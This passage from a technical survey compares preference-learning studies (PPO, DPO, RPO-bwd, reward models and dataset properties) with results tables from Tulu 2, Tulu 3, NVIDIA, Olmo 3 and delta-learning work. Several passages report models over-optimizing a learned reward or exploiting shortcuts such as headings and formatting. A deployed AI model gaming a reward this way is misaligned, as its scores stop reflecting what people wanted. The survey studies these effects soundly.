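| 13B, UltraFeedback | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The four reward models differed by 4.2 points when used to pick answers but by only 1.2 after PPO. The larger UltraFeedback model helped mainly with mathematics. PPO with this model and prompts from GSM8K's training set raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. Even the weakest reward model improved on the starting model by 5.8 points when used to pick answers, so the experiment does not show what a poor reward model would do.

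Ivison and colleagues concluded that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and, last, the prompts used for PPO. A check on Llama 3 8B supports ranking PPO above DPO but not ranking the prompts last. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. The paper's text puts DPO ahead in this check, which contradicts its own scores. Replacing some of the prompts with mathematics and coding prompts then lowered the average to 58.9, mostly because the reasoning score fell by 20 points. The same change had lowered Tulu 2's score by only 0.4 points. The Llama 3 drop was the largest effect in that check, though it may have been one failed run.

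### A reward model in the role of the true judge

Benchmark scores may not show how well an algorithm learns preferences, because the benchmark and the dataset's labels may measure different things. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by using a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, both to label the data and to evaluate the results. It stood in for the people whose preferences a developer wants to satisfy.

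The experiments began with SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B. Each model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The judge scored the responses, and the best response to each prompt was paired with a random one of the others. After training, the judge compared each model's responses to new prompts with those of its SFT version.

RPO-bwd is NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) with the KL distance. The online version of RPO with the squared distance is leave-one-out REINFORCE. The offline results in the table use two responses per prompt.

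| Method | Reward signal | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, offline | true judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| DPO, offline | true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO-bwd, offline | true judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| KTO, offline | true judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Squared distance, offline | true judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RPO-bwd, online | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared distance, online | true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
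| RPO-bwd, online | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared distance, online | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

DPO, SimPO and offline RPO-bwd nearly tie when their settings are tuned. The 95% confidence intervals at 8B are ±1.1 to ±1.5 points, and the 70B figures come from single runs. Unlike DPO, RPO-bwd also took into account how much better the chosen response was than the rejected one, but this brought no clear gain in win rate.

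KTO and the squared distance did worse at both model sizes. In theory, the squared-distance and KL versions, which belong to the same mathematical family, have the same optimum when the target gaps are finite and consistent. But the KL version scored 5.8 points higher than the squared-distance version at 8B and 6.6 points higher at 70B. Tuning may have given the two versions different effective values of beta, and so different targets.

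Changes to the data had mixed effects. Synthetic prompts lowered DPO's win rate from 70.5% to 67.3% on test prompts from real conversations but raised it from 71.6% to 73.3% on AlpacaEval's prompts. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference. Regenerating the dataset from the improved model helped much more, with the 8B model's win rate rising from 68.0% after one round of DPO to 83.0% after three, although the later rounds also used new prompts.

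The largest effect came from replacing the judge with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs that DPO used. As online training continued, the language model over-optimized this learned reward, which kept rising while the judge's scores fell. The win rates in the table are for the best saved versions, which NVIDIA selected using the judge's scores on separate prompts. A developer without access to that judge might have chosen worse versions.

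The drops of 21.3 and 32.8 points are the gaps between a perfect reward and an imperfect one, so they are the most a better reward model could add in this set-up. No perfect reward is available for human preferences, but tasks with checkable answers can provide one that is close to perfect.

### Why the learned reward model helped in one study and failed in the other

In the Tulu 2 experiments, PPO with a learned reward model beat DPO by 0.7 points when both were trained on the same preference pairs. In NVIDIA's experiments, DPO beat online RPO-bwd with a learned reward model by 13.2 points at 8B and 28.8 points at 70B. NVIDIA did not test PPO itself, but its online methods, like PPO, generated responses and learned from the reward model's scores.

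Both studies started their reward models from an SFT model and trained them for one pass through the preference pairs, but the pairs differed. UltraFeedback contains responses from 17 models, from GPT-4 down to much weaker ones, so the two responses in a pair can differ greatly in quality. NVIDIA's pairs consist of two responses from the same SFT model, so they probably differ less and are harder to tell apart. Such pairs also suit DPO because they are on-policy at the start of training. In the Tulu 2 experiments, DPO had to learn from other models' responses, while PPO could generate its own.

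Ivison and colleagues also limited how far PPO could exploit the reward model. They stopped after one epoch and set beta to 0.05 for the 13B reward model, because overall performance fell sharply at smaller values. When they trained for longer, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but scores on GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, eventually declined. NVIDIA searched betas from 0.0001 to 0.01 for its online 8B runs. The rewards in the two studies may have different scales, so the betas are not directly comparable, but a weaker penalty in NVIDIA's runs would help explain the over-optimization.

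The two studies also judged success differently. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with the judge that labelled the data, so any error in the learned reward model could lower the result. Most of the Tulu 2 benchmarks measure other things, such as whether code is correct. PPO-trained models also wrote out their reasoning more often than DPO-trained ones, which may have helped on mathematics even if the reward model did not capture the labeller's preferences.

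This difference in measurement cannot be the whole explanation. PPO led DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 3.4 points across the five datasets, even though that benchmark uses a version of GPT-4 as its judge and GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback. The quality of the reward model, the source of the pairs and the limits on optimization probably all contributed. Neither study varied these one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

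Other work has found DPO better in some experiments and PPO better in others. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), DPO beat PPO because PPO produced responses unlike the reward model's training data, and the reward model scored them too highly. DPO cannot fail this way, though it can overfit its dataset. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* cites earlier experiments in which PPO consistently beat DPO when PPO used large batches, normalized advantages and a gradually updated reference model.

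Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested how the choice between ordinary reward models affects results when no perfect judge is available. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to reason at length before answering general requests. The table shows the average score over seven benchmarks of chat, writing, instruction following and knowledge. Each row after the main set-up changes one factor. The SFT model scored 31.2 before GRPO.

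| Set-up | Average |
|---|---|
| Main set-up: Skywork-V1 reward model, WildChat prompts, SFT on Gemini's responses | 42.1 |
| Skywork-V2 reward model | 42.6 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 30.2 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 39.2 |
| Random prompts from the Tulu 3 SFT data | 37.1 |
| SFT on GPT-4.1-mini's responses | 42.4 |

With ArmoRM, the model ended up slightly worse than before GRPO. One of the chat benchmarks runs from −100 to 100, which inflates the drop from 42.1 to 30.2. Rescaling that benchmark to 0 to 100 reduces the drop to about 9 points and the largest drop from changing the prompts to about 4, so the reward still had about twice the effect of the prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues also tried PPO and a form of DPO that samples its pairs from the current model, but GRPO performed best overall.

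The reward models here differ by more than the 1.2 points between the Tulu 2 reward models only because ArmoRM is included. The two Skywork models differ by just 0.5 points. Chatbot Arena similarly widened the range for datasets. The newer Skywork model raised the chat average from 35.4 to 39.0 but lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 61.7 to 47.7, a trade-off that a single average can hide.

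### Training reports from developers

Later training reports do not confirm the order of factors that Ivison and colleagues proposed, and they were not designed to test it. Developers want a good model and usually stop exploring an option once it looks unpromising. The reports are also not fully independent of the earlier study. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both come from the Allen Institute, and Lambert, whose textbook ranks data above the choice of algorithm, co-wrote the Tulu 2 study.

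For Tulu 3, the developers compared four algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model with an average of 55.7:

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 | 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO, which divides each log-probability by the length of the response, improved on the starting model. But it was also tried the most times, and its scores varied by 10.5 points depending on the settings alone. Reducing training from three epochs to one raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. Ordinary DPO was tried only with three epochs, so part of the 2.1-point difference between the two methods' best scores may come from the amount of training.

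Changes to the preference data had smaller effects at 8B, where the averages for 14 mixtures ranged from 60.5 to 62.3. The best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and by 3.3 points at 70B. Labelling the same 10,000 prompts and responses with each of five language models gave averages between 56.6 and 57.3. All these mixtures and labelling models were reasonable candidates for a final product, unlike some of the 14 datasets in the Tulu 2 study.

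Some of the differences at 70B may also be random. When the Tulu 3 developers repeated SFT at that size with three random seeds, the average scores ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. SFT is an earlier stage of training, but this spread shows that a gap of 2 or 3 points between single runs need not be due to better data.

A small experiment in *Tulu 3* shows that the best dataset can depend on the settings. The developers trained the 70B model with DPO on two mixtures:

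| Learning rate | Mixture 1 | Mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000005 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 0.0000002 | 71.2 | 74.4 |

Mixture 1 is 1.6 points better than Mixture 2 at the higher learning rate but 3.2 points worse at the lower one.

The same developers repeated the comparison of PPO and DPO later in the project, with a reward model trained on DPO's preference mixture and the same prompts. This time PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower. They had trained the reward model only once and had not tried to improve it. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO, or 14 times the machine time. Even if better tuning recovered the small advantage seen with Tulu 2, a developer might gain more by using the extra machine time for further experiments with DPO.

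In *Olmo 3* (2025), the type of algorithm determined whether certain responses were useful. The developers had Qwen3 32B write reasoning and answers for their prompts. Further SFT on these responses made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO improved it when they paired each response with a poorer, rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The data were not identical, since DPO needed the rejected responses, but SFT could not have benefited from imitating those.

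DPO raised the 32B reasoning model's average over its 17 published scores from 69.7 to 71.7, and online RL then raised it to 73.4. Continuing the RL run from 750 to 2,300 steps, with the same prompts, reward and algorithm, brought the average to 76.3, mainly through better safety and instruction following. The extra steps therefore added 2.9 points, compared with 2.0 from DPO.

The choice of SFT data had larger effects. In tests on an earlier model, replacing part of a base mixture or adding another source changed the average from 39.2 to between 34.5 and 47.3. The best mixture also contained more examples than the base, so quality was not the only difference. The developers found RL experiments too slow and expensive to test every combination of dataset and algorithm. They tested changes to the RL algorithm mainly on mathematics and reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model. *Olmo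 3* therefore does not show whether data or the algorithm matters more in the RL stage.

Two reports from 2026 support the view that data matters, but they keep the algorithm fixed. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used DPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on different preference datasets. The older OLMo 2 preference mixture raised the model's average score by 3.18 points. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B raised it by only 0.17 points, although the same recipe had helped Olmo 3, a large reasoning model.

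*Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, describes an automated search over mixtures of DPO data that raised the developers' combined score from 0.20, with a hand-chosen mixture, to 0.70. The combined score is a geometric mean, so one very low result can pull it down. For example, two tasks with scores of 0.8 and 0.05 have a combined score of 0.20, and raising only the weaker score to 0.6 would bring it to 0.69. The mixture that worked best on the small model used in the search would have done worse than the hand-chosen one on the full-size model, so the developers had to continue the search at full size.

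## Experiments on which properties of a preference dataset drive the result

One preference dataset may be better than another because its chosen outputs are better, its rejected outputs are worse, its labels are more accurate, or it covers more prompts. To decide what to pay for, developers need to know which of these matters. Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite advice. One concludes that the quality of the chosen outputs matters most, and the other that a gap in quality between two weak outputs is enough to improve a model.

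### What DPO learns from chosen and rejected outputs

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, express DPO's optimum in terms of two distributions: π_w, from which the chosen outputs for a prompt come, and π_l, from which the rejected ones come. They assume that the two outputs in a pair are drawn independently. For any outputs a and b, the dataset then prefers a to b with frequency π_w(a)·π_l(b), and b to a with frequency π_w(b)·π_l(a). DPO's loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of these frequencies:

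$$s(a) - s(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

The implicit reward of each output is therefore log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant. It also equals β log(π/π_ref), so the optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This result does not require the Bradley-Terry model. The next table applies the result to the three videos from the earlier example, where the rejected videos also come from the reference model.

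| Video | Reference and rejected | Chosen | Chosen / rejected | Optimum at beta = 1 | Optimum at beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| V | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| W | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With beta at 1, the rejected distribution cancels the reference model and DPO reproduces the chosen distribution. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the chosen outputs limit what DPO can achieve. But with a smaller beta, the formula allows DPO to go well beyond the chosen outputs. W makes up only half of the chosen videos, yet the policy produces it 77% of the time with beta at 0.5 and more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1, the value Pan and colleagues use in their experiments.

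The independence assumption also fails for many datasets. A judge usually chooses between two outputs, so whether one is chosen depends on what the other is. Suppose that people compare each pair of videos equally often and vote as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With the resulting shares of chosen and rejected videos, the formula gives W a probability of 0.66 at a beta of 1, whereas DPO's true optimum is 0.53. The assumption is more realistic when one model generates all the chosen outputs and another generates all the rejected ones.

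### Good outputs that the data do not contain

In another theorem, Pan and colleagues state that a DPO step does not change the probability of a high-reward output that is not in the data. In their proof, they adjust each output's log-ratio separately and ignore the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the dataset contains only U and V, and V always wins. A small step might raise V's log-probability by 0.1 and lower U's by 0.1. U, V and W would then have values of 0.452, 0.332 and 0.200, and dividing by their sum, 0.984, raises W to 0.203. With only one label per pair, training keeps widening the gap between V and U, and V eventually takes probability from W too. Once the gap in log-ratio reaches 6, W has fallen to 0.03. So a good output missing from the data can become more likely or nearly disappear.

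As the theorem shows, nothing in the loss specifically favours W. In a real network, though, shared parameters can also raise or lower W's probability.

### Changing one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues tested their account on Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that had not yet been trained on preferences. They collected responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts from several sources, scored them with a reward model, and sorted the responses to each prompt into five tiers from best to worst. They ran DPO either with the best responses as chosen while varying the rejected ones, or with the worst responses as rejected while varying the chosen ones. Each score is an average over three random seeds. The last column averages scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following, truthfulness and mathematics.

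| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the four other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 68.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 69.1 |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 10.7 points. Making the rejected responses worse, from high to worst, raised it by only 2.9 points, even though their average reward changed more (by 5.3 points, compared with 4.0 for the chosen responses). On the other four tests, the effects were closer, at 2.9 and about 2 points.

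Pan and colleagues report that performance did not change steadily with the quality of the rejected responses. In their UltraFeedback results, though, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose each time that quality was lowered. There was no such trend on Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset with 4,603 prompts.

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the rejected ones fixed also widens the gap between them. To separate the two effects, the researchers built further datasets from UltraFeedback in which they held either the gap or the chosen responses constant:

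| Change | Size of the change in reward score | Gain on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, gap about 3.5 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| Better chosen responses, gap about 1.4 | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen responses | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The quality of the chosen responses clearly mattered more in this experiment. But the gaps between the chosen and rejected responses were all positive and fairly large, so the experiment does not show what happens when the two are nearly equal.

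Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with SFT on the best responses, using a version of DPO in which the current model wrote the rejected responses during training. Lowering the probability of a model's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, so their theory predicts that this method is close to SFT with a KL penalty. Consistent with this, DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and SFT reached 35.8%. SFT alone nearly tripled the starting model's win rate, so the best responses were well above that model's level in chat.

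### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng, Ivison and colleagues, proposes that a model can improve by learning from the difference between two responses no better than its own, even if imitating the better of the two would make the model worse.

The simplest test counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to make almost every word a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three headings left it at about 6. No response in the data had 81 headings, so the model had moved far beyond the data in the direction of the preference.

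For a more realistic test, the researchers replaced the Tulu 3 preference data, which relies on large models to write responses and GPT-4o to judge them. In the new data, a small model wrote all the chosen responses, and an even smaller one from the same family wrote all the rejected ones. The table shows the average over 11 benchmarks. The starting model, again Tulu-3-8B-SFT, averaged 57.2.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Average after DPO |
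|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3 dataset | several models | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched the original dataset. Even responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 11.4 points lower than the starting model, improved the starting model by 2.1 points. However, the average over six safety tests fell from 93.2 to 85.5 with the pairs that preferred the 3B Qwen model's responses to the 1.5B model's, and to 87.3 with the Tulu 3 data. The 3B model was easier to trick into unsafe answers than the 1.5B model, so the tuned model may have learned the wrong preference from these pairs about how to handle such tricks.

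Geng and colleagues then trained on preference data from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until they were roughly as good as the starting model's own, after which the gains were small. Two datasets made the model worse, both with chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. Chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, and the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

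Their mathematical explanation uses a simple classifier trained to prefer a weak teacher's labels to those of an even weaker teacher. Subtracting the weaker teacher's influence leaves a direction that points, on balance, toward the correct answer. With many dimensions, the teachers' remaining errors are unlikely to line up with the student's. For example, with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate.

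*Olmo 3* later applied this idea to long reasoning by pairing responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The developers chose this method because few openly available models wrote out their reasoning, so they could not assemble the varied pool that a judge needs. For their model without long reasoning, combining such pairs with judged pairs worked better than using either alone.

The same kind of data can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes applying DPO with Olmo 3's reasoning pairs to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its subnetworks, called experts, for each token. DPO lowered accuracy below the SFT model's until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts. A conventional model trained with the same recipe did not have this problem.

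### Whether the two results conflict

Both studies started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT, so different starting models do not explain the disagreement. The formula from Pan and colleagues predicts the gains from weak pairs. Suppose the reference model produces videos U, V and W with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an expected reward of 1.3. The chosen videos follow probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with an expected reward of 0.9, and the rejected ones follow 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. SFT on the chosen videos would lower the model's expected reward to 0.9. DPO with beta at 1 has its optimum at 0.07, 0.16 and 0.78, which raises the expected reward to 1.7.

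The experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both find that widening an already adequate gap adds little. The choice of benchmark explains part of the remaining difference. Pan and colleagues draw their main conclusion from AlpacaEval 2, and in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, the AlpacaEval 2 score also depended heavily on the source of the chosen responses. It rose by 20.3 points between the two Qwen datasets, while the 11-benchmark average rose by 4.1.

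Studies disagree on whether better chosen responses keep helping once they are above the model's own level. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the Tulu 3 dataset at 4.44 out of 5 and those from the 3B Qwen model at 3.98, yet the two datasets performed equally well. Pan and colleagues saw large gains up to their highest tier, but they used the same settings for every dataset, whereas Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and beta for each. The two studies also used different judges to score quality, so it is unclear whether Pan and colleagues' lower tiers were above or below the level at which gains levelled off for Geng and colleagues.

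When a developer's model is weaker than the available chosen responses, it makes sense to get better responses, and SFT may capture much of the benefit. If the model's own responses are already as good, a reliable contrast between chosen and rejected responses is more useful.

### Random errors and systematic errors in labels

Ivison and colleagues concluded from their 14 datasets that choosing correctly between two responses matters more than the quality of the responses. This fits the results for weak pairs, although their datasets also differed in prompts and subject matter. Still, random labelling errors can weaken training without reversing its direction. If a labeller reverses 20% of the votes on the three videos at random, W beats U in 73% of comparisons instead of 88%, and DPO's target gap falls from 2 to about 1.

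Geng and colleagues found similar robustness in practice. Their rule labelled the larger model's response as better in every pair, and GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the rest to match GPT-4o's judgements gave almost the same average, 62.9 compared with 63.4. The direction of the preferences still matters, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3 when it learned to prefer its own responses to a 3B model's, but fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed every label.

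Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful, because a model can learn the pattern. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, calculates how well an irrelevant feature, such as bold text, identifies the chosen response when the same two models write every pair:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left|p_c - p_r\right|$$

Here p_c and p_r are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the feature. If the chosen model uses bold text in 90% of its responses and the rejected model in 30%, bold text alone identifies the chosen response 80% of the time. A larger dataset does not weaken this shortcut, but drawing both the chosen and rejected responses from many models can weaken it, unless better models also tend to use more bold text.

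Curci and colleagues kept the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference dataset and replaced its responses. The original data, built with many models and a judge, raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average benchmark score by 4.80 points, whereas data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. During training, models given single-pair data identified the chosen response about 27 percentage points more often than those given the original data, yet they improved less on benchmarks. In the Qwen3 data, the larger model's response was longer in about 82% of cases. Length was not the only clue, since responses from paired OLMo 2 models differed little in length and also gave poor results. For one of these OLMo 2 model pairs, a classifier given only formatting could largely separate the chosen from the rejected responses to mathematics problems.

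These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single-pair data raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the original OLMo 2 data did (54.8). Length may partly explain the difference, because their chosen responses, from the 3B Qwen model, were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a preference for length would not have helped the model fit the labels.

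Increasing the number of models supplying responses to nine, without a judge, raised the gain for Gemma2-2B from 0.82 to 2.00 points and for Qwen2-1.5B from 0.55 to 1.45, but did not help Mistral 7B. All three remained well below their results with judged data. The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect.

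Whether the final answer is correct may also matter less than it seems. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on pairs of solutions to the same 3,500 mathematics problems. They used four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the chosen and rejected solutions. All four raised mathematics accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. Preferring right answers to wrong ones worked best. The researchers infer that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. But the gains are small and appear even with reversed labels, so they could also come from a general effect of DPO training. Testing a dataset with random labels would help to separate the two explanations.

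### Selecting pairs by reward gap

If some preference pairs are more useful for training than others, developers can score them beforehand and keep only the best. Earlier methods often selected pairs with a large gap between the preferred and rejected responses according to a reward model. Others selected pairs with a small gap in the policy's implicit reward, on the grounds that the policy had not yet learned them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that these rules often conflict. For example, if a pair has a large gap by both measures, the first rule keeps it and the second discards it.

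At the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, the two gaps are equal. Huang and colleagues therefore score a pair by how much the policy still has to learn:

$$M = \left|r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right| - \left|s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\right|$$

The absolute values guard against errors by the reward model. In one example, the reward model rated a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy rated the correct one 5.5 higher. Without absolute values, the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average, so the mistake would look like an excellent training example. With them, the score is 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

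This protection also gives a low score to pairs where the reward model is right and the policy is confidently wrong, although the policy may need to learn from those pairs. Poly-DPO makes a similar trade-off on image data when it reduces the weight of pairs that contradict the policy. The ranking also depends on beta, which scales the implicit gap. With a very small beta, the method reduces to choosing the pairs with the largest reward-model gaps.

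Huang and colleagues compared several rules for selecting 40% of a preference dataset, and their own rule gave the best results for both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often for pairs selected by this rule than for pairs selected by a version without the absolute values. The comparison supports choosing pairs by what a particular model has yet to learn, so the best subset may differ between models.

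Lee and colleagues had a language model score both solutions in each reasoning pair on five criteria, including factual accuracy and whether each step followed from the one before. They then selected pairs by the gap between the two solutions' scores. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps matched or beat training on the full set of 16,500, and step-by-step coherence was the most consistent criterion. Even training on 1,000 selected pairs raised accuracy on hard mathematics problems by up to 2.3 points.

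### Size and range of the dataset

Even without such selection, using more pairs does not always improve results. Geng and colleagues usually got slightly better results from part of their 264,806 pairs than from all of them. The *Olmo 3* developers tuned dataset size because stopping DPO early was important for performance. In both cases, using fewer pairs also meant fewer training steps, so the benefit may come from less training rather than better data.

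*Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) studied the range of a dataset, as distinct from its size, on simulated control tasks. For its ExORL datasets, the researchers collected data with methods that explore widely without a task in mind, then added each task's rewards. With these data, ordinary RL algorithms matched or beat algorithms designed for offline training. Offline algorithms mainly prevent a policy from choosing actions that it overvalues because they are rare in the data, and this protection is less necessary when the data include a wide range of actions.

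The result is an early example of better data making a specialized algorithm unnecessary. Fine-tuning a generator is a harder case because any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses to a prompt, while exploration can cover much of what a simulated robot can do.

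## Experiments on whether a reward or a dataset carries over to other tasks

Developers often take a reward model or preference dataset that did well in other experiments and use it with a different starting model and different prompts. This works only if a higher reward score reflects a more general improvement. In the video experiments, training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score but made the videos worse by other measures, whereas training on AI feedback also raised human ratings.

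### What each kind of feedback can judge

| Feedback | What it can judge | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Anything a rater notices | A person's time for every comparison | Raters disagree, or prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer |
| AI judgments | Anything that instructions can describe | Running a large model on every output | Results depend on the instructions |
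| Learned reward model | Whatever separated the outputs in its training pairs | Collecting the pairs, then little | Unreliable scores on unfamiliar outputs |
| Simple metric | One property, such as length or motion | Almost nothing | Ignores every other property |
| Automatic checker | Whether an answer matches or a test passes | Writing the answers or tests | Accepts bad reasoning or misreads the format |

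Checkers are the hardest to fool on the tasks they cover. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that checkers need a known answer or an exact specification, and many check only the final result. Learned reward models can score questions without a known answer, but their accuracy can drop when the subject, difficulty or format changes. AI judges that write a critique before scoring usually pick better answers than reward models that output only a number, but they use more computation.

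Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, compared learned reward models, AI judges and a simple length-based rule on pairs of answers from the same language model, one correct and one incorrect. The best reward model chose the correct answer 69% of the time. Claude 3.5 did so 68% of the time with one set of judging instructions and 59% with another. The length-based rule scored 46%, worse than guessing, and only 31% on coding problems. Human preferences were harder to predict. Even a combination of several AI judges agreed with only 68.6% of individual votes.

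### Test accuracy and the model trained with the reward

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better output higher. To test whether higher accuracy leads to a better chatbot, Frick and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct nine times with offline DPO, using a different reward model each time. The starting model generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response was used as the chosen response and one from a randomly drawn rank as the rejected response. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models.

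The nine models received ratings between 1172 and 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The untrained model was rated 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produced the lowest-rated model. It is apparently the same reward model that was used as the true judge in NVIDIA's experiments. DPO on its labels did well in those experiments, but they used a different starting model, and the reward model that supplied the labels also judged the results.

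Accuracy on a separate set of Chatbot Arena votes predicted these ratings well, with a correlation of 0.77. Weighting the result toward each reward model's weakest kinds of prompt raised the correlation to 0.80. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ratings. With only nine models, though, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The test votes and the final votes also came from the same website, so the test resembled the intended use unusually closely.

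Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran their tests without human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed, and each in turn served as the true reward for the other nine. They then measured what share of the possible gain was achieved with a substitute reward. For example, if using the true reward would raise the score from 1 to 3 and using the substitute raised it to 2, the share was half. A reward model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure when the model only picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when PPO trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

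*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in a larger test. Its benchmark requires a reward model to pick the one correct response among four, mostly for prompts that no earlier benchmark contains. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance when each model picked the best of 16 answers. The researchers also trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, provided they suited the policy and the prompts. DPO on the same preference data had raised the average from 54.1 to 60.3, and PPO with these reward models roughly matched it.

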